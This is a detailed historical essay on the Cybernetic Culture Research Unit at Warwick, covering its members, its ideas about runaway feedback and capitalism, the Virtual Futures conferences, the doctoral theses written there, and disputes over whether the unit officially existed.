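# The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at Warwick, 1995 to 2003

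## Warwick and Birmingham before the unit, 1992 to 1995

The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) was a small group of philosophers, students and artists that formed around the cultural theorist Sadie Plant at the University of Warwick, in the English Midlands, in October 1995. Its members mixed philosophy with science fiction, dance music and, later, occult number systems. They lost their place in the university in 1998 and drifted apart in the early 2000s. Many of them knew each other before the unit formed, through Warwick's philosophy department and through Plant's teaching at the University of Birmingham.

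### Land at Warwick, Plant at Birmingham

Most British philosophers at the time worked in the analytic tradition, which centres on logic and language. Warwick drew students who wanted continental philosophy, the mostly German and French tradition running from Hegel and Nietzsche to Jacques Derrida. In *Renegade Academia*, the music critic Simon Reynolds (1999) reported that Warwick had a reputation as the country's leading centre for such work and, with about 120 postgraduates, was the largest graduate school in philosophy outside Oxford.

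Nick Land became a lecturer at Warwick in 1987, straight after a doctorate on Martin Heidegger at Essex. (Justin Barton, who was on the edge of Land's circle, implies it was 1988.) Land's book *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), on the French writer Georges Bataille, mixed serious commentary with prose poetry and plenty of abuse directed at academic life.

Accounts of Land as a teacher differ. In Prospect's *Nick Land* (2017), a former doctoral student remembered a brilliant and immature supervisor, usually stoned, who gave a staff talk called "Putting the Rat back Into Rationality". Land proposed looking at death from the standpoint of the rats that carried the Black Death, as a swarm without individuals. When an older professor asked how this fitted into human experience, Land answered that human experience was about as worthy of study as that of sea slugs. The student wrote this decades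 later, after Land had become a figure on the far right, and the piece casts Land as Satan.

Maya B. Kronic, who arrived as an undergraduate in 1993 and then went by Robin Mackay, gives a warmer picture of Land in the readthis.wtf interview *Towards a Transcendental Deduction of Jungle*. Kronic remembers him as an open, enquiring man who went to the bar after class and wanted to hear what everyone else was working on. Undergraduates, doctoral students and some staff mixed there, and a loose circle that included people from literature, computer science and biology grew up around his course on current French philosophy. Kronic warns that the memories are not wholly reliable, but Reynolds heard something similar from a colleague of Land's, who added that the "gang of groupies" fell apart whenever Land was on sabbatical.

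A zine called ***collapse came out of this circle, and Kronic published it around 1995 and 1996. Its name came from the title of a chapter about the band Loop in one of Reynolds's books. Kronic used to steal the philosophy department's photocopying card, which covered part of the cost. The print shop refused to print the cover of the second issue because the staff thought some of the images were pornographic. Land described himself in the zine as "a palsied mantis constructed from black jumpers and secondhand Sega circuitry". Reynolds counts the zine among the CCRU's activities, but Kronic describes it as a private venture, and Kronic's account seems more reliable on who made it.

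Plant grew up in Birmingham and took her doctorate at Manchester. Her thesis was on the Situationist International, a group of European artists and revolutionaries, active from 1957 to 1972, who held that modern capitalism had turned life into a spectacle for people to watch. The thesis became her first book, *The Most Radical Gesture* (1992). She then taught cultural studies at Birmingham, in the department that had been the Centre for Contemporary Cultural Studies, famous in the 1970s for Stuart Hall and for research on youth subcultures. By Reynolds's account, the spirit of those years had gone before she arrived, and her students kept her going because they shared her enthusiasm for raves and digital technology. She and Land were a couple for about two years in this period and stayed close afterwards.

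Several of those students performed together as Switch. Kronic lists the members as Mark Fisher, Rob Heath, Steve Metcalf, Tim Burdsey and Angus Carlyle, who was based in Manchester. They gave joint talks in front of video clips cut together from *Terminator* and *Predator*, sometimes with a soundtrack. Fisher called the aim "cultural production", meaning theory that affected an audience the way a film or a record does. Kronic had not seen anyone do this at an academic event before.

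### Runaway feedback and "Cyberpositive"

The two groups shared a vocabulary, which Kronic calls "a weird kind of abstruse machinic Esperanto". Most of it came from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) and *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), by the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. They described minds, societies and economies as machines that channel flows, and capitalism as a force that "deterritorialises", meaning that it pulls people, goods and customs loose from whatever held them in place, then ties them down again in new ways. Cyberpunk, the science fiction of William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) and its successors, supplied images of computer networks, artificial intelligence and street crime. The music they shared was techno and jungle, a British dance style built from fast, cut-up drum samples and heavy bass.

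Cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s, is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea is feedback, in which the result of a process affects the process itself. A thermostat uses negative feedback by cutting the heat when the room gets too warm, so the temperature settles. A microphone held up to its own loudspeaker produces positive feedback, since each pass makes the sound louder until it howls. Synthetic Zerø's *Fanged Noumena* (2019) reproduces a passage in which Land draws the same contrast and connects it to Deleuze and Guattari's terms. In Land's account, negative feedback "suppresses difference and seeks equilibrium" and so ties things down, while positive feedback escapes equilibrium and sets them loose.

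Plant and Land had built an essay, *Cyberpositive* (1994), on this contrast. They first presented it in 1992 at Pharmakon, a symposium on drug culture, and Matthew Fuller printed it two years later in his collection *Unnatural*. The essay begins with the disasters in the news: global warming, AIDS, computer viruses and the loss of economic control. Seen from inside history, these look like catastrophe, which Plant and Land define as "the past coming apart". They contrast this with anastrophe, "the future coming together", and suggest that people are mistaking a convergence for a breakdown.

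Plant and Land then criticize Wiener, arguing that he wanted cybernetics to be a tool of human command over nature and history, and that his preference for stability came from his work on guiding weapons. In a science built on that model, stable processes count as healthy and runaway ones as threats. Plant and Land keep this distinction but side with the runaway processes, which grow by feeding on their own results and which they call "cyberpositive".

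Their main example is capital, which grows regardless of anyone's plan and becomes "abstract positive feedback, organizing itself". Addiction works the same way in a single body, because the more a user takes, the more the user wants. They treat consumer demand as the same loop spread through a whole population. The essay therefore digresses at length on Coca-Cola, which originally contained cocaine, showed twentieth-century businesses how to create a market, and left the drug itself to the cartels.

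Finally, they argue that efforts to stop a runaway process become part of it. They say that each advance in security technology opens new ways in faster than it closes old ones, and that in the war on drugs capitalism is fighting its own markets. They call the apparatus of borders, police and medicine the Human Security System. They conclude that the left's old complaint about alienation is obsolete, because it promised people a return and there is nothing to return to. Reynolds read the essay as a challenge to the left-wing orthodoxy of British universities.

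This is one-sided as economics. In the textbook account, prices work by *negative* feedback: a shortage pushes the price up, buyers cut back, suppliers produce more, and the gap closes. Speculative booms and reinvested profits do feed on themselves, but Plant and Land give no way to tell which kind of feedback will prevail in a given market, or what would stop a runaway loop. They rely heavily on analogy, and some of their analogies are poor. For instance, they claim without evidence that postwar vaccination weakened the immune system.

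### Capitalism as an invasion from the future

In his own essays of the same years, Land predicted that the runaway process would lead to artificial intelligence overtaking human intelligence. Barton (2016), in *Explorations*, quotes at length from "Circuitries", which Land published in 1992 in a volume of *Pli*, Warwick's journal of philosophy. In it, Land allows that machines might need a few more decades to overtake humans, but thinks it superstitious to expect human rule to last for centuries. "Human brains are to thinking what medieval villages were to engineering", he writes. Barton finds nearly all of Land's later position in the essay, except the explicit idea of a technological singularity, the point at which self-improving machines carry events beyond human understanding.

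Land made the boldest statement a year later in *Machinic Desire*. He took from *Anti-Oedipus* the picture of desire as an impersonal flow through machines, and made capital the force that frees it. In a sentence that Triple Ampersand (2025) quotes, he wrote that what humans experience as the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial ...", which has to build itself entirely out of the resources of its enemy, humanity. Here the intelligence is still being built, and capitalism is how its construction looks to the people whose labour and inventions go into it. The usual paraphrase, that Land thought capitalism *is* an artificial intelligence, is close but slightly too simple.

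Land's *Meltdown*, a 1994 text that the CCRU later printed, tells the same story at greater speed. Trade and technology begin to drive each other in the Renaissance, social order crumbles, and markets "learn to manufacture intelligence". Land also gives the dates 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years and each later gap is half the one before, so the series approaches 2012 but can never pass it. The dates illustrate acceleration neatly but are weak as a historical finding, because anyone who starts at 1500 and keeps halving the distance to 2012 will get the same ones, whatever happened in those years. Barton remembers 2012 as the predicted climax and does not think its failure matters much, since the general idea needs no particular date.

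Land's phrase "from the future" is harder to interpret. A modest reading is that a process that keeps improving its own means will look, in hindsight, as if its end had been pulling it along. But Land went further, writing of the future's influence on its past and of a future already accessible as "virtuality", Deleuze's term for what is real without yet being actual. The claim is stronger as a story than as a theory of time, because he does not explain how a later event could bring about an earlier one.

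Land did have a source for the politics. "Meltdown" quotes the page of *Anti-Oedipus* where Deleuze and Guattari ask whether the revolutionary path is to withdraw from the world market or to go further with it and "accelerate the process". They pose this as a question and include a "perhaps". Land wrote as though they had settled it, and other readers of Deleuze and Guattari attacked him on that point when he read "Meltdown" aloud.

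### Virtual Futures, 1994 and 1995

Warwick hosted Virtual Futures, a conference on technology and philosophy, from 6 to 8 May 1994. Dan O'Hara, who helped run it, puts attendance at about 300 on the Virtual Futures website. He recalls that the organisers had almost no budget, so they advertised over the early web and funded the event with a club night by House of God, a Birmingham techno collective. Speakers included the Australian performance artist Stelarc, the novelist Pat Cadigan and the writer Manuel De Landa. Plant gave a talk called "Coming Across the Future", and Land had the closing slot.

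Stivale (1994), an American scholar of French who had been one of the main speakers, reported on the discussion to an email list three weeks later in *Charles J. Stivale's Synopsis of VF 1994*. He had found some of the Warwick people devoted to *Anti-Oedipus*, which they took as a licence to break down structures without limit, while he and others preferred the more cautious *A Thousand Plateaus*. After Land's talk, De Landa argued for caution, saying that structures torn down too fast come back harder than before. Land objected to his use of the word "we". When Land said that tools were already available, Ivan Benjamin asked him for an example, and Stivale writes that Land "fell (dramatically) silent." David Porush, an American literary scholar, later called it irresponsible to take such pleasure in an apocalypse, and Land replied that he had no sympathy with the concept of responsibility.

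Stivale took part in this quarrel and admits that he was reconstructing it, but the request for an example was fair. If the process runs by itself, it is not obvious what anybody is supposed to do about it. Diane Beddoes, a doctoral student at Warwick, also told Land that he needed a better story than an instruction to deterritorialise.

The conference of 26 to 28 May 1995 was much bigger. Durham (1995), in *Cyber seers*, a report for the *Times Higher Education Supplement* of 16 June, counted 540 people, each paying £30 for the weekend. Later figures are higher. O'Hara, writing in 2007 on the Virtual Futures site, remembered almost a thousand in the main hall on the Saturday evening, while Virtual Futures' *Conferences* gives over 800 for the whole event. Durham's figure is preferable because he wrote within weeks of the conference, and the organisers had a reason to count registrations,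 which supplied nine-tenths of the income. People without tickets may have swelled the Saturday crowd.

De Landa lectured to a packed room late on the Friday and complained about Deleuze and Guattari's obscure prose and bad geology. Stelarc let a muscle stimulator jerk his left arm with 50-volt shocks. The French artist Orlan showed film of surgeons operating on her face, which by O'Hara's account made several people vomit. Switch also appeared, and Plant chaired a panel on cyberfeminism, the movement that claimed the new networks for women. *Virtual Futures 1995*, by the Australian artists' group VNS Matrix, lists Cadigan and two of the group's members among the speakers.

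Later accounts sometimes credit these conferences to the CCRU, but postgraduates ran them, and the CCRU did not exist until October 1995. Durham names Eric Cassidy, Dan O'Hara and Otto Imken as the organisers in both years, and Virtual Futures' *Wire up, jack in, and mutate*, a preview of the 1995 event, names the same three. For 1994 that list omits Broadhurst Dixon. In *Virtual Futures*, the book that came out of the conferences, Broadhurst Dixon and Cassidy (1998) state that the two of them organised the first one and that O'Hara helped for the last two weeks. In November 2017 the conference's Twitter account named all four and called the idea that the CCRU had been involved "revisionist history", and Joan Broadhurst reposted the message. Reynolds, who was friendly to the CCRU, credits it only with the 1996 conference, as does the arts wiki Monoskop's page *Cybernetic Culture Research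 Unit*. The confusion is understandable, because Land, Plant and Switch all appeared at the conferences before the unit began.

Durham wrote that by then a new group had displaced Derrida's followers as the department's radicals. It had no settled name, and he suggested "cybernetic materialists". Cassidy told him that it consisted of Land, Plant and about seven in ten of the graduate students, although Plant was still a lecturer at Birmingham. Durham reported that she would join the Warwick philosophy faculty in the autumn.

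## The unit's first eighteen months, October 1995 to March 1997

The CCRU began when Plant took up her post at Warwick in the autumn of 1995. In an email to Reynolds, the group wrote that it "retrochronically triggers itself from October 1995", using Plant as a "screen" and the university as a "temporary habitat". The wording is a joke about time running backwards, but the date agrees with independent evidence. Durham had reported in June that she would come in the autumn, and Tate's short biography, *Sadie Plant*, says she lectured at Birmingham until 1995 and was then a research fellow in philosophy at Warwick until 1997. By 1996, *the people*, from the Austrian arts festival Ars Electronica, listed her as director of Warwick's "Cybernetic Culture Unit".

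In the readthis.wtf interview, Kronic says "I believe" Warwick hired Plant in 1996, but this is probably a slip. Later in the interview, Kronic dates a piece credited partly to the CCRU to January 1996. Kronic and the philosopher Ray Brassier also gave the year as 1995 in their introduction to *Fanged Noumena* (2011), a collection of Land's writings. *Fanged Noumena: Amuse-bouche* (2026), a post on Torpedo the Ark, a former Warwick doctoral student's blog, reproduces the passage.

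Some online sources also date the unit to 1993 or 1994. This is the least plausible dating, because Plant was still working in Birmingham then. It may come from confusing the unit with the circle around Land or with the first Virtual Futures.

### Who belonged

Kronic says the group never had membership cards, but lists its core during its years at Warwick as Plant, Land, Mark Fisher, Anna Greenspan, Suzanne Livingston, Steve Goodman and Luciana Parisi. This is the best list available, since Kronic worked with all of them. It leaves out Kronic, who made much of the group's early music and designed its journal.

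Fisher and Livingston followed Plant from Birmingham. Fisher had performed with Switch and been in an electronic punk band called D-Generation. Livingston, who was not in Switch, later did much of the CCRU's graphic work. Goodman and Parisi came during the first year to study with Plant. Goodman, a Scot with degrees in law and philosophy, had DJed funk and hip-hop before he took up jungle, and he later became known as the producer Kode9. Greenspan started a master's degree at about the same time. Land was the only one of the seven who already had a job at Warwick.

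Other people came and went. Kronic counts the writer Kodwo Eshun, the philosopher Iain Hamilton Grant, Rohit Lekhi and Tom Epps as associates of the unit. Eshun wrote about music for *The Wire* and *i-D*, and called himself a "concept-engineer", someone who takes the useful parts of a theory without worrying whether all of it is true.

Maggie Roberts and Ranu Mukherjee were the core of Orphan Drift, a group of artists allied with the unit. They had met each other as students at the Royal College of Art, and they met Land in 1993. Roberts told Reynolds that Land wanted images and physical sensations to feed his writing, and that in return they could phone him to ask what a black hole was. The catalogue for the group's first show grew into a 437-page book, *Cyberpositive* (1995). It shares its title with Plant and Land's essay and mixes chunks of their prose with samples from other writers,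 whom the artists name only in a list at the end.

Later membership lists are looser. Monoskop counts Orphan Drift and Matthew Fuller as members, though Fuller was an independent media activist whose main link to the group was publishing some of its writing. Other online lists add Brassier, the novelist Hari Kunzru and the artists Jake and Dinos Chapman. Brassier was a graduate student in the department, Kronic remembers seeing Kunzru around, and a Chapman etching is on the cover of *Fanged Noumena*, but none of this makes them members. Steve Metcalf's status is less clear, since Reynolds calls him a member, while Kronic remembers him as part of Switch and says he never came to Warwick.

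### What they were writing

Livingston, Goodman, Fisher and Greenspan all submitted doctoral theses in the philosophy department between December 1998 and September 2000. This was well after Plant had left, so the theses are better evidence of how the work developed than of what anyone thought in 1996.

In *Touch-Sensitive* (1998), Livingston argued that television, video and virtual reality act more like touch, affecting the nervous system below the level of conscious thought and changing the body through feedback. Most theories instead treat an image as a copy of something else, which the viewer has to interpret. Livingston connected this view of images to the feminist philosopher Luce Irigaray's claim that Western thought also casts women as faithful copies of a male original. She argued that both images and female bodies can do things that their supposed originals never intended.

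*Turbulence* (Goodman, 1999) took its model from the physics of fluids. In laminar flow a liquid moves in smooth layers, while in turbulent flow it breaks up into eddies. Goodman compared laminar flow to the state, which channels populations as an engineer channels water, and turbulent flow to what Deleuze and Guattari call the "war machine", a mobile form of organisation that the state has not captured. He then applied the comparison to guerrilla warfare, the Gulf War and the Los Angeles riots.

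*Capitalism's Transcendental Time Machine* (Greenspan, 2000) starts with Immanuel Kant, the most conventional starting point of the four. Ancient philosophers had tied time to the movement of the heavens, but Kant made it a fixed frame within which all movement and change take place. Greenspan argued that the mechanical clock did something similar in practice. It measures identical hours whatever the season or the light, and employers can put a price on them. Her last chapter is about Y2K, the turn of the millennium, which many people expected to crash the world's computers. She thanked the "Ccru" for its help with the thesis.

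Parisi's later book *Abstract Sex* shows her subject. *Luciana Parisi Interview* (Fuller, 2004) starts from the biologist Lynn Margulis's definition of sex as the mixing of genes in organisms, a process that need not involve copulation or gender.

Fisher's thesis, *Flatline Constructs* (Fisher, 1999), is the closest to the group's collective writing. It begins with a character in Gustav Meyrink's novel *The Golem* who watches scraps of paper blow around a square and wonders whether people are moved in the same way while believing in free will. Fisher sets this beside the psychologist Sherry Turkle's research on children, who readily said that a computer has a psychology but is not alive. He asks whether humans might be as "dead" as machines, rather than the usual question of whether machines might be alive.

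Fisher's "Gothic flatline", a term he adapted from William Gibson, is a level of description that doesn't distinguish living things from lifeless ones, and at which something can act without being alive. Xenogothic's *Introduction to ‘Flatline Constructs’* (2017) contrasts this with the common habit of attributing human agency to objects. Fisher calls his approach Gothic Materialism. He keeps the vampires and zombies of horror fiction but drops the supernatural, and he finds the same blurred boundary between living and lifeless in cybernetics. An obvious difficulty is that a difference can still exist when a description leaves it out. For example, a thermostat and a shivering person both regulate temperature, but only the person minds the cold.

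Fisher also explains why the group wrote in a strange mixture of genres. The French theorist Jean Baudrillard had argued that theory and science fiction could no longer remain separate kinds of writing in a world full of simulations. Fisher therefore treated novels and films as "already intensely theoretical", a phrase Torpedo the Ark quotes from the new edition Zer0 Books published in 2025. On this view, *Neuromancer* and *Blade Runner* already contain ideas about capitalism and machines, and the critic can argue with those ideas directly. This is a good reason to take fiction seriously, but it doesn't help the critic decide which of the ideas are true.

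The 2025 edition has a foreword by Adam Jones, who links Fisher's vampires to Marx's remark that capital lives by sucking living labour. Jones writes that Fisher took this as a description of what capital does, not just a simile. Jones also calls the CCRU a "quasi-department" made up of "junglist professors" and graduate students who liked Deleuze, Burroughs and amphetamines, though it had no professors. He says that the group's leader, whom he does not name, later had a mental collapse and became the philosopher of "Neoreaction", a far-right movement. He means Land, but Plant was in charge for the first eighteen months. Torpedo the Ark objects that leaving out Land's name makes Fisher harder to understand. The objection is fair, because Fisher's introduction quotes Grant's remark that the Terminator has already been in the past "distributing microchips to accelerate its advent", which applies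 Land's idea of an invasion from the future to a film character.

### The making of "Swarmachines"

Reynolds describes a "frantic atmosphere" in the first year, with reading groups, lecture series and sessions for sharing research. The group used a room in the philosophy department as a common room. The Birmingham students knew film, pop music and cultural studies, while the Warwick students knew more philosophy, so they taught each other. Fisher introduced Kronic to Paul Gilroy's *The Black Atlantic*, a study of black culture on both sides of the ocean, and the two talked for hours about Kant. Their sources on cybernetics were Wiener, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and, less conventionally, William Burroughs on addiction.

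Kronic explains the words "cybernetic culture" in two ways: computers were playing a growing part in making culture, and culture was itself a cybernetic system, in which sounds, images and phrases spread, break up and recombine in new forms. This second idea turned positive feedback into the practical problem of how to make a piece of culture that gets people to pass it on. The group thought jungle producers had solved this problem, and wanted to write the way those producers worked.

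"Swarmachines" was an early attempt at collective writing. Organisers of a conference at the Haçienda, the Manchester nightclub, had invited Plant to speak about situationism, the subject of her first book. In the readthis.wtf interview, Kronic describes how the group turned the invitation into a joint performance. Everyone wrote something, then they sat on the floor of Fisher's flat in Birmingham, cut up the pages, argued about the order and taped the pieces together. Burroughs had made this cut-up method famous, but he generally cut up texts to suit himself, while the group decided together and lost track of who had written which sentences.

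Next they recorded themselves reading the text. The day before the conference, Kronic and Fisher sat at a PC and put a different effect on each voice. After about four hours they were so bored that they picked effects almost at random. Kronic had mixed a jungle soundtrack on a four-track cassette recorder, using its speed control to match the tempo of the records. They laid the voices over the music, mixed everything down to one cassette and took it to Manchester. Kronic calls the whole thing "totally inept cyberpunk".

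The text builds up to the boast "alienated and loving it". This was a provocation at a conference on situationism, because the situationists' main complaint about capitalism was that it cut people off from their own lives. Fisher later explained to Reynolds that people can be alienated only if they first had some authentic nature to lose, and the group thought everything was synthetic from the start. He took the idea partly from *Blade Runner*, whose manufactured workers rebel without any natural state to go back to. But a worker can object to exhaustion, low pay or having no say in the job without believing in a lost human essence.

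Kronic dates the performance of "Swarmachines" to January 1996, but the CCRU's *Resume*, a list of events and publications from the group's website, dates it to autumn 1996. January is more likely. Kronic remembers mixing the music before Goodman was around to help, and the credit, "SWITCH/***collapse/CCRU", suggests that these were still separate names. The *Resume* also gives some support to the earlier date, because it lists performances in reverse chronological order from 2001 and puts "Swarmachines" last, below two pieces from spring 1996. "Fall 1996" looks like a typing error or a bad guess. The text appeared in print in Paris in 1997.

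Kronic and Land had a more technical reason for caring about jungle. Slowing down a tape also lowers its pitch. A digital sampler can make a voice last longer at the same pitch by cutting the sound into tiny slices and repeating them. The joins between slices produce a metallic shimmer, which jungle producers liked and kept. They also repeated drum hits faster and faster until the hits blurred into a note.

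Kronic concluded that notes and beats are only packaging for a continuous material of sound. At a party, with Land scribbling in a notebook, they called this "the transcendental deduction of jungle", after the part of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* which argues that certain basic concepts must apply to all experience. Kronic also suggests that time may be an artificial form that human perception happens to have. This does not follow from anything a sampler does, because although the machine separates pitch from duration, it still plays its slices one after another.

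### Afro-Futures and Virtual Futures 1996

The CCRU dates Afro-Futures, a seminar held at Warwick, to February 1996. Eshun was the guest of honour and Goodman played records. Kronic, whose memory of the event is hazy, played a track called "Dread Afriq". The seminar's ideas came largely from Gilroy. Slavery had torn people from their cultures, and their descendants had made new ones out of whatever was available, as when hip-hop DJs in the Bronx took up records by the German electronic group Kraftwerk. To the CCRU this looked like cyberpunk in real life. Kronic regards the seminar as pioneering. It was early for a British philosophy department, although the American critic Mark Dery had already coined the word "Afrofuturism".

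The third Virtual Futures, subtitled "Datableed", followed in May. It was advertised as "an antidisciplinary event", and DJ sets alternated with talks by De Landa, Cadigan, Eshun, the journalists Mark Sinker and Steve Beard, and the Australian artist Linda Dement. Reynolds writes that the CCRU organised all of it. But Kronic, one of the organisers, recalls that most of the founders had left, and that Kronic and a couple of others were trying to keep the conference going while the CCRU pulled it in its own direction "with a kind of evangelistic fervour". Kronic's account deserves more weight because it is first-hand and doesn't flatter anyone involved.

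The planning split the organisers. One side wanted to discuss complex systems, biotechnology and cybernetics in the strict technical sense. The other, around the CCRU, wanted performance and was willing to be looser with the science. Fisher led this side and was, in Kronic's words, "sometimes borderline malicious". His opponents complained that the newcomers did not know philosophy well and were trying to take over. Kronic concedes the second charge and thinks that only Land's presence held the two sides together.

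They also quarrelled about music. Techno, with its steady four beats to the bar, came to represent the technical side, and jungle, with its broken rhythms, the CCRU. Kronic admits that this was partly caricature. Land believed, and Kronic thinks he still believes, that you should produce a schism if you can.

The CCRU got much of what it wanted. Four or five speakers delivered their texts over music made for the event. Angus Carlyle of Switch talked about boxing and the body over a filtered loop from the hip-hop group Wu-Tang Clan, and Lekhi read a piece called "Black Bedlam". The most elaborate piece was "Katasonix", with words by Land, music by Kronic and a contribution from Orphan Drift. Kronic built the track from breakbeats chosen to match the sounds of speech, and has since been unable to find a copy.

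The audience was divided too. People who had been coming since 1994 wanted to know why nobody was talking about cyberspace. Their complaint was fair, since the conference had built its name on technology and the organisers had changed the subject. The conference's finances were also a mess because no one running it knew how to handle money. Kronic thinks this got the philosophy department into trouble and is why there was no Virtual Futures the following year.

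That autumn the group performed a piece called "Grey Matter" at a conference in Leeds, and Kronic cut up a recording of Greenspan reading it to make a jungle track. Goodman and Kronic also ran a jungle night, Ko::Labs, at the Warwick students' union. In the winter of 1997 the group brought out the first issue of its own journal, *Abstract Culture*. Each issue, or "swarm", was a bundle of five separate pamphlets. Kronic says it was much more coherent than ***collapse, which had been "delirious technoid nonsense made for the sake of making something".

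### Judith Williamson's objection

Judith Williamson, a professor of cultural history at Middlesex University and a critic in the Marxist tradition, had several public arguments with Plant, Land and their students. She told Reynolds that they were guilty of "inevitabilism". If capital is a flow that sweeps through people whatever they want, nobody is to blame for where it goes, and Williamson thought most of capitalism's flows did serious harm. "Human will is not nothing", she said, and pointed to great acts of courage and altruism in history.

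She disliked the group's manner as well. After a row in the bar of the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London, she found it "spooky" that Land and his companions spoke as one, when she could not have got twenty of her own students to agree. In Torpedo the Ark, a former Warwick doctoral student who was not in the CCRU recalls something similar. One of Land's followers condemned him for quoting Albert Camus, whom they considered a sentimental humanist, in his thesis. He found Land himself polite and personable.

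Plant replied in *Zeros + Ones* (1997) that "nothing takes the credit--or the blame" for runaway processes or for attempts to regulate them. She accepted that political struggles have effects, but thought cultures were too complex for anyone's intentions to explain how they change. She also denied that capitalism was a single thing that one could be for or against. Drawing on De Landa and the historian Fernand Braudel, she described it as an accidental mixture of two opposed tendencies, free trading from below and control by states and corporations from above. Fisher likewise placed the real struggle inside capitalism. He dismissed the Marxist hope that its contradictions would bring it down: "Nothing ever died of contradictions!"

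This answers part of the objection. You can deny that anybody steers history without believing that its course is fixed, and Plant's distinction lets someone support street markets and oppose monopolies. But Williamson was also asking about responsibility, and people are responsible for what they do, as a minister is for closing a coal mine, even when they cannot control how everything turns out.

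Plant did not stick to her own principle either. She had supported the miners' strike in the 1980s, but by the time Reynolds interviewed her she thought cultures flourish and die as species do. She also said the Conservative government's privatisations and welfare cuts had been a real revolution and had helped bring about the boom in British pop, fashion and art. Crediting the government with that boom is inconsistent with blaming nobody for the decline of the pit villages.

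Williamson also complained that the group used ideas from chaos and complexity theory as metaphors and then denied that they were metaphors. Goodman held that the same processes really do occur at every scale, in oceans and in societies. That could be true in particular cases, but a resemblance isn't enough to show it. A physicist can calculate the speed at which water in a given pipe is likely to become turbulent. Anyone claiming that a crowd does the same thing would need to say what they are measuring and what result would prove them wrong.

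## Plant's departure, the unit's status and Land's resignation, 1997 to 1998

Plant resigned in March 1997, about eighteen months after she arrived. By then the unit had an office, a journal and a director, but the university had never formally approved it.

### What Warwick had planned

Andrew Benjamin, the philosophy department's director of graduate studies, told Reynolds that Warwick had set up the unit for Plant when it hired her as a research fellow, and had temporarily attached it to philosophy because she worked on Deleuze and Guattari. The plan was for the unit to become independent later, and for its postgraduates to register with it instead of with the philosophy department.

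To become official, a research centre had to pass through several university committees, and an outside committee had to oversee its standards. Benjamin gave no details, but rules Warwick published about twenty years later for a politics research centre give some idea of what was involved, though the procedure in 1997 may have been different. Under those rules, the head of department recommends a director and the faculty board appoints them, normally for three years. The director has to consult a management committee about strategy. The members are staff and research students whose interests fit the centre's aims.

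Plant left before anyone had finished the unit's paperwork. Her students therefore stayed registered in philosophy, and philosophers continued to assess their work. Outsiders such as Ars Electronica, which had listed Plant as the unit's director, could hardly have known that the paperwork was incomplete.

### Why Plant left

Plant told Reynolds that she had never really wanted to be an academic and had just fallen into it. She was about to give up university work in 1995 when she was offered the fellowship, and the promise of her own research centre persuaded her to try once more. When she went to see the vice-chancellor about leaving, he complained that the feminite writer Germaine Greer, who had taught English at Warwick, "pulled this on us as well". Plant already had another career writing for newspapers and appearing on BBC radio, and *Zeros + Ones* came out later in 1997.

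Kronic gives a less favourable account of the university in the readthis.wtf interview. Kronic says people in the department complained that Plant's work was not philosophy, asked why she was there, and let her know how they felt. Kronic got the impression that she felt unwelcome and saw no reason to put up with it. Kronic also guesses that the university had hired her to look innovative, but admits to not knowing much about the department's internal politics.

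These explanations are compatible. A successful writer could afford to leave, and colleagues who doubted that she belonged there gave her less reason to stay. Benjamin attributed the outcome to Plant alone, saying that the unit would have been viable if she had "decided to pursue an academic career". That explanation leaves out what the department might have done to keep her.

### Did the unit exist?

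Benjamin told Reynolds that because Plant left early, the official position would have to be that the CCRU "didn't ever exist". "There is no conspiracy, it's so pedestrian," he said. He added that the unit had existed informally and still did. Students met for seminars in an office with CCRU on the door, about 50 metres down the corridor from his own, and to that extent it was "a thriving entity". The office would disappear at the end of the year.

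The group said its activities had embarrassed the department, which then shut it down. The group compared itself to Kurtz, the officer in *Apocalypse Now* who gets results by methods the army cannot accept. In its email to Reynolds, it called itself "the name of a door" in the philosophy department, where the official position was now that it "does not, has not, and will never exist".

This sounds like Benjamin, but the meaning is different. Benjamin was talking about a procedure that nobody had completed, and he thought the unit could have succeeded. The words "will never" make an administrative lapse sound like a decree. The group was probably not adapting what he told Reynolds. *Simon's interview with CCRU (1998)* (Reynolds, 2005), a shorter version of the article that Fisher reposted on his blog, dates the line to November 1997, and Reynolds seems to have done his interviews the following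 year. Benjamin or a colleague may have said something similar earlier.

In *A Short Prehistory of Ccru* (1999), the Ccru attributed the sentence to "an official statement" from its former base, without naming an author or a document. The piece also claims that the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, who died in 1937, had been infected with "Ccru-virus", so it is not a reliable source on university administration. Writers have since repeated the sentence as fact. *Nick Land November*, a 2025 column in the magazine Spike, attributes it to "official Warwick records".

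The group's story of its closure has spread in a similar way. In a note, the publisher Urbanomic states as fact that the unit's activity disturbed the department, "resulting in the termination of the unit". The sentence is nearly identical to one in the shorter version of Reynolds's article, and both misname one of the conferences "Virotechnology". But Reynolds's sentence begins with "According to CCRU", which Urbanomic left out.

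Benjamin is the more reliable source on the unit's formal status, and Kronic, who was sympathetic to the group, agrees that it was "never really an officially acknowledged entity". But Benjamin's explanation is incomplete. After Plant resigned, the university decided to wind the unit down and let Land direct it for one more year. It could have completed the application with Land as director. Nobody explains why it didn't, but the most likely reason is the department's low opinion of the group's work. Fisher told Reynolds that the department's strategy was "to wait for it to die rather than to actively kill it", which fits the evidence better than the group's talk of termination.

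### Disputes over doctoral work

According to Reynolds, Warwick had expected something closer to internet studies. Benjamin admitted to "mixed feelings" about what Plant and Land did, and called cyber-theory a "meaningless term". He had nothing against Deleuze, and was proud that the department's Deleuzians got on with its Derrideans and even its analytic philosophers. But he considered the department's work rigorous, and an administrative colleague remarked that philosophy journals had published "very little" by the CCRU. The group did publish "Flatlines" in *Pli*, the department's own journal, in 1998.

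Fisher had a particularly bad time. In the readthis.wtf interview, Kronic remembers him going to meeting after meeting to justify a thesis that discussed *Toy Story* alongside Baudrillard. His reviewers told him it was not philosophy, it was not rigorous, and he had not read enough. Kronic thinks these meetings shaped Fisher's later criticism of intellectual authority and class, and probably made him keener to write "pop theory" that did not need a university's approval.

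Fisher complained to Reynolds that students were not allowed to follow a subject where it led, "Because who would mark it?!" He said a member of the department had challenged Livingston's work, for example, by asking "what's neurology got to do with capitalism?" Livingston was interested in how flashing and flickering images might change perception over the long term, and advertisers, MTV and rave promoters already used such effects. If companies make money by acting on people's nervous systems, neurology can help explain how.

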